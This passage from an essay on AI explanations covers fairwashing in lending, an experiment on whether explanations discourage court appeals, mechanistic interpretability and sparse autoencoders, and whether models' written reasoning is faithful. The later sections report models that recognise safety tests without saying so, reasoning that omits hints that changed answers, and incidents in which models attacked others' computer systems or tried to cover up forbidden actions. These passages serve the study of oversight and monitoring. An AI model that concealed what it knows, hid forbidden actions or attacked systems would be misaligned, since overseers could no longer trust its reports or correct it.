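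A company can also use an imitation of its model to make the model look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues called this "fairwashing" in 2019 and wrote a program to search for simple rules that closely match an unfair model's decisions but treat groups more equally. Suppose a lender decides on 1,000 applications and refuses 100 qualified women because they are women. Rules that approve those 100 and agree with the lender on everyone else match 90% of its decisions. The lender could publish these rules as a reasonably accurate explanation, although they leave out all the discrimination.

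Slack and colleagues had to design special models to make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. The second lender doesn't need a special model, because everything it tells the applicant is correct. She could discover the problem only by learning how the lender treated similar men.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people who lose a court case. In the experiment, described in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest received no explanation. All participants answered on seven-point scales.

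People who received no explanation rated their intention to appeal at 5.26, compared with 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute much of this to people feeling respected by the court, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

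The researchers present the result as good for courts, since explanations made an unwelcome ruling seem more legitimate. This spares people pointless appeals when the ruling is right, but it may also stop them from getting a wrong ruling corrected.

Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and an appeal always corrects a wrong ruling. Suppose also that explanations reduce the share of people who appeal from 40% to 30%, whether or not the ruling was right.

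| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against right rulings | 360 | 270 |
| Wrong rulings corrected | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong rulings left standing | 60 | 70 |

The explanations prevent 90 pointless appeals but leave ten more people with a wrong ruling. A better explanation would discourage appeals against right rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones.

The experiment didn't compare right and wrong rulings, so it can't show whether these explanations helped people tell them apart. There is some reason to doubt that they did. A general explanation of how the AI works reduced people's intention to appeal by 0.80 points, even though it contained nothing about their own case. An explanation of the recommendation reduced it by only slightly more, 0.93 points. People may reasonably trust a ruling more if they learn that the system behind it is reliable, but they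 still need to know whether it made a mistake in their case.

Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish between two purposes of explanations, respecting people's dignity and correcting errors. Explanations may have made people feel that the court respected their dignity, which is valuable even if they then lose. But if explanations also discourage justified appeals, they fail at correcting errors. The participants were only imagining their rulings, and someone facing prison or a large debt might be harder to discourage. To find out whether explanations do more good than harm, researchers could put errors into some of the rulings and count how often people appeal against the flawed rulings and the sound ones.

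### What access and fixed rules could repair

If the problem is that lenders choose among explanations, regulators could choose for them. For example, they could require lenders to report, for each feature an applicant can change, the smallest change that would get the loan approved if nothing else changed. The first applicant would then hear about both her income and her debt. Regulators could also fix the comparison group for feature attributions, so that lenders couldn't shift the main reason from one feature to another by picking a different group.

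This rule wouldn't work for every model. On a dataset of breast tumours, Bordt and colleagues found many counterfactuals that changed only one feature for a simple weighted model, but none for a random forest of similar accuracy. For models like the random forest, regulators would have to allow counterfactuals that change several features at once, which would again increase the number of possible explanations. Lenders could still choose a model whose official explanations suited them.

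Another possible rule would require lenders to approve anyone who made the reported change within, say, six months. Lenders would then have a strong reason to report changes that work, and an applicant who paid off €5,000 would no longer have to worry that the lender had changed its model in the meantime.

None of these rules would expose the second lender's treatment of women. An auditor could easily expose it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in gender. If the lender instead used something associated with gender, such as part-time work, the auditor would have to compare how men and women with similar repayment prospects fared overall. Bordt and colleagues conclude from this that an auditor needs to be able to run the model even to check that the lender's explanations have anything to do with it, and that once she can run it, she should ignore the explanations and test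 the model directly.

That is good advice for auditors, but it leaves out the applicant. An audit could establish that a lender treats men and women alike without revealing that it recorded one woman's debt as €15,000 when she owed €10,000. With the correct figure, the applicant in the first example would have scored 3 and got her loan. She could spot this mistake if the lender showed her the data it used, without any explanation method. According to the Court of Justice, one purpose of the right of access is to let people check that their data are correct.

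Auditors would also need time and money. Bordt and colleagues warn that even an auditor with the source code and training data may struggle to examine a system that a large team built, and that a company can still influence it through its choice of data and settings. The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling lets authorities and courts see information that a company calls secret, but CK first had to complain and then spend years in litigation. Martens and colleagues would put more of the burden on developers of explanation methods by making them tell regulators in advance about the risks of their explanations.

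The lender could also replace the black box with an interpretable model. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism wouldn't apply to such models, although they knew of no research testing them between parties with opposed interests. If the second lender had to publish its formula, everyone would see that it deducts 1.5 points from women. The first applicant could work out every change that would get her a loan, including ones the lender would rather not mention. The Court ruled that handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but this formula has only two terms.

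## Whether studying the inside of language models escapes the criticism

A language model is a neural network that writes text one word or part of a word at a time. Its output depends on billions of weights, so its developer can't publish a two-term formula for it, as a lender can. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the parts of a network that carry out its computation. Some of them think their work is a science and escapes the criticism of other explanation methods, because they can change a part of the network and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

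### Changing a part to see what it does

As a language model reads a question, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany a concept, such as Texas. They call such a pattern a feature, using the word for something inside the network rather than for an input. A pattern that appears whenever a text mentions Texas might still play no part in the answer. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen, weaken or replace the pattern while the model is running and check whether the answer changes.

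Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), gives the example of a model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers call such a group of features a circuit. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by replacing the Texas features with features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

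A saliency map could at best have highlighted the word "Dallas", whereas the experiment identified an intermediate step, Texas, that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The experiment could also have failed. It was like pasting a watermark onto a picture of a car, except that the researchers made the change inside the model. The account is incomplete, though, because the same study found a second route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Its method also gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

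### How "mechanistic" came to name a community

Much research described as mechanistic has no causal test of this kind. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four meanings of the word. Under the strictest, a study must discover causal mechanisms inside the network that explain how it gets from input to output. One example is the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Given "ABABA", it locates the B that followed an earlier A and helps the model predict another B. This meaning excludes experiments that only compare inputs with outputs, and studies that only find correlations between activations and inputs.

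A looser technical meaning of "mechanistic" covers any study of a model's activations or weights. The other two meanings are cultural, and refer either to work by members of a particular community or to all research on interpreting AI models.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while studying image classifiers at OpenAI, to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, which were attracting growing doubts. He and several colleagues then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Specialists in language processing were already studying the insides of these models and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside that field and took up the work because they feared that AI could threaten humanity's survival. They published mostly on internet forums, and the specialists complained that they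 were reinventing existing methods. As the new community attracted students and grants, many of the specialists began to call their own work mechanistic interpretability too.

Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic research now rarely mentions causality, and that the community has taken up gradient-based feature attribution, the kind of method Olah had wanted to distinguish his work from. So calling a study mechanistic is no evidence that it tested a cause. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), want philosophers to help clarify the field's concepts, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving. Lipton's complaint that researchers use "interpretable" without defining it also applies to "mechanistic".

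### An MRI scan for AI

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks developers need to see inside their models because they cannot rule out dangerous behaviour by watching from outside. He is especially concerned about deception, since asking a model whether it is deceptive is unreliable. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of faults, and in 2025 he expected it within five to ten years. Anthropic also set itself the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

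He concedes that there is still a gap between finding concepts in a model and doing anything useful with them. As early evidence that researchers can close it, he describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, and some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. The exercise doesn't show how much the tools helped, because those teams might have found the fault without them.

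Hendrycks and Hiscott argued the opposite a month later in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare a large AI model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can grasp takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They say that if such a short explanation could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Rudin used similar reasoning against models that imitate black boxes.

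This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but researchers can ask about one behaviour at a time, as they did with Dallas. Hendrycks and Hiscott partly answer this by arguing that any short account leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla involved in one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those parts performed it less well, so the explanation was incomplete even for that task.

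They also argue that more than a decade of research has produced almost nothing of lasting value. Their list of failures includes saliency maps, which is unfair to mechanistic interpretability in its strict sense, since Olah gave it that name to distinguish it from such work. A more relevant example on their list is a study of the language model BERT. Researchers thought they had found what made one neuron respond, but on a second collection of texts it responded most strongly to quite different sentences.

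Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns spread across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. This approach also involves examining and changing a model's internals, so it counts as mechanistic in the looser technical sense. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much detail is worth pursuing.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

The dispute became more concrete in 2025, when researchers compared the most popular mechanistic tool with cheaper alternatives. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It takes a list of activations $x$ and converts it into a much longer list $z$, then tries to rebuild the original from that:

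$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero, and training chooses the weights $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term measures how badly the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ match the real ones. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each nonzero entry of $z$. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe the model's activations at any moment with a few entries out of many thousands, and researchers treat each entry as a feature. They usually use another language model to label each feature based on the texts that activate it. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, although Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

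This training does not ensure that a feature matches an idea a person would recognise, or that its label is right. Bordt and colleagues extend their comparison with statistics to mechanistic interpretability. Like a statistic, a feature needs an argument for what it means.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 500 concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. They took the concepts from the autoencoders' own labels. In the detection test, a method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not, some of which used a related word in a different sense. The table gives AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

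In the steering test, a method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for its use of the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1) = 1.5$, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

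| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Gives a language model instructions in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
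| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen from examples | Uses the feature that best separates labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Finds the main direction in which pairs of examples differ | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Word counts | Counts the words in the text | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | Attributes a classifier's output to parts of the text | 0.426 | – |

Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both detection and steering. The difference in means, which only subtracts one average from another, was much better at detection, and asking the model to mention a concept worked more than five times as well as steering it with a feature. Linear artificial tomography, which comes from the critics' preferred approach, representation engineering, scored even lower than sparse autoencoders at steering. Integrated gradients did worse than guessing.

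Much of the autoencoder's failure at detection seems to come from the labels on its features. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so it often contained a suitable feature with a different label. But anyone who has labelled examples can use the difference in means, which takes less computation and scored higher. Word counts scored 0.914, so the detection test may have been fairly easy to pass on vocabulary alone.

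Google DeepMind's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own work, announcing in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since offered a partial defence in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. With these labels, steering came close to the LoRA score on several of the site's forums, though it still trailed prompting. Choosing features by their likely effect on the output improved steering only a little, which suggests that features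 with good labels often cause what the labels describe.

But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, while the earlier test had sampled 500 concepts, so the autoencoder was steering towards topics it was known to represent well. A developer who needs to control some other concept may not find a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage" to the model, and recommend it for checking what a feature does, not for use in products.

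Suppressor variables can also mislead researchers who study the inside of language models. The weights that detect a feature may partly cancel noise, so Jørgensen and Hansen instead interpret the feature from the weights that rebuild the activations.

A sparse autoencoder can find a concept that nobody thought to look for, while the difference in means requires someone to name a concept and collect examples of it. This may be the best reason to use an autoencoder, but none of these tests covers it. To test whether it helps developers find faults, researchers could hide unfamiliar faults in several models and compare teams that have an autoencoder with teams that don't.

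### The laboratories change their aims

Both of the companies most closely associated with mechanistic interpretability have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Neel Nanda and colleagues described Google DeepMind's change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Their team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that it considers important for making advanced AI safe and where its skills give it an advantage. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommended tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for the larger safety problem.

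Their motivating example came from Anthropic, whose researchers intervened inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weaken its recognition that it was in a safety test. A model that recognises such a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, which makes the result hard to trust. The researchers needed to find and change one aspect of the model's processing, and could leave the rest unexplained.

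Anthropic announced its own change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new work that describes models at other levels of detail. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Meanwhile, Anthropic needed to investigate real incidents in which its models had attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted.

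The question "What is it for?" has a much better answer for these programmes than for the typical paper that Freiesleben and König criticised. The users are developers and safety researchers who want to find out why a model misbehaved or catch it misbehaving. Researchers can also test a tool fairly by comparing the number of faults it finds with the number people find by reading the model's output alone. Anthropic already runs monitors based on its interpretability tools, but they are well short of the goal Amodei set for 2027, and the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

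The answer also leaves out people such as rejected loan applicants, who gain nothing from a tool that helps Anthropic investigate an incident. Amodei suggested that interpretability could allow models to be used in areas such as mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations, but neither company's new programme is aimed at the people such decisions affect.

Some researchers object to choosing work by its expected use, because scientists often make their most important discoveries out of curiosity and could not have predicted the benefits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* values interpretability as a way to learn from models as well as to control them. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempted such work from their criticism, although they count sparse autoencoders and mechanistic interpretability among the post-hoc methods whose practical impact has been limited. A study of how a model adds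 numbers can be good science even if it helps nobody. The researchers still need to test the mechanism they propose and, if they claim that the study makes models safer, to show how.

### When models explain themselves

Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will usually reply with something clear and plausible. These replies, and the reasoning many models write before they answer, are the explanations most people now see. Readers can find them persuasive even when they don't accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

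A language model produces an explanation of its answer in the same way as any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. It has learned from many human explanations what a good one looks like, but ordinary training doesn't require its explanation to describe the computation in its activations that produced the answer. In their 2025 study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a mismatch between the two when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once, one estimating the total and the other working out its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it instead described the method taught in schools, in which one adds the 6 and the 9 and carries the 1.

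Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to be faithful, because the model reads its own earlier words and can use them as working notes as it continues. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often such reasoning left out something important. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer with the hint present, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

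So in most of these cases the written reasoning omitted something that had apparently changed the answer. The figures don't show that 61% to 75% of all written reasoning is unfaithful, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. If a long calculation is too hard for the model to do without notes, the notes have to contain at least some of the real steps. This safeguard weakens as models improve and need notes less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

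Anthropic has therefore tried to turn the activations themselves into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes a list of activations in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but had not said so in its output.

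This method has an advantage over asking the model, because a description unrelated to the activations would be useless for rebuilding them. But a description can contain a false detail and still let the second copy rebuild the activations well enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and they checked their main findings with independent methods. Even an accurate description may include information in the activations that the model did not use. To learn whether the model's recognition of a test affected its answer, researchers still have to change that part of the activations and run the model again.
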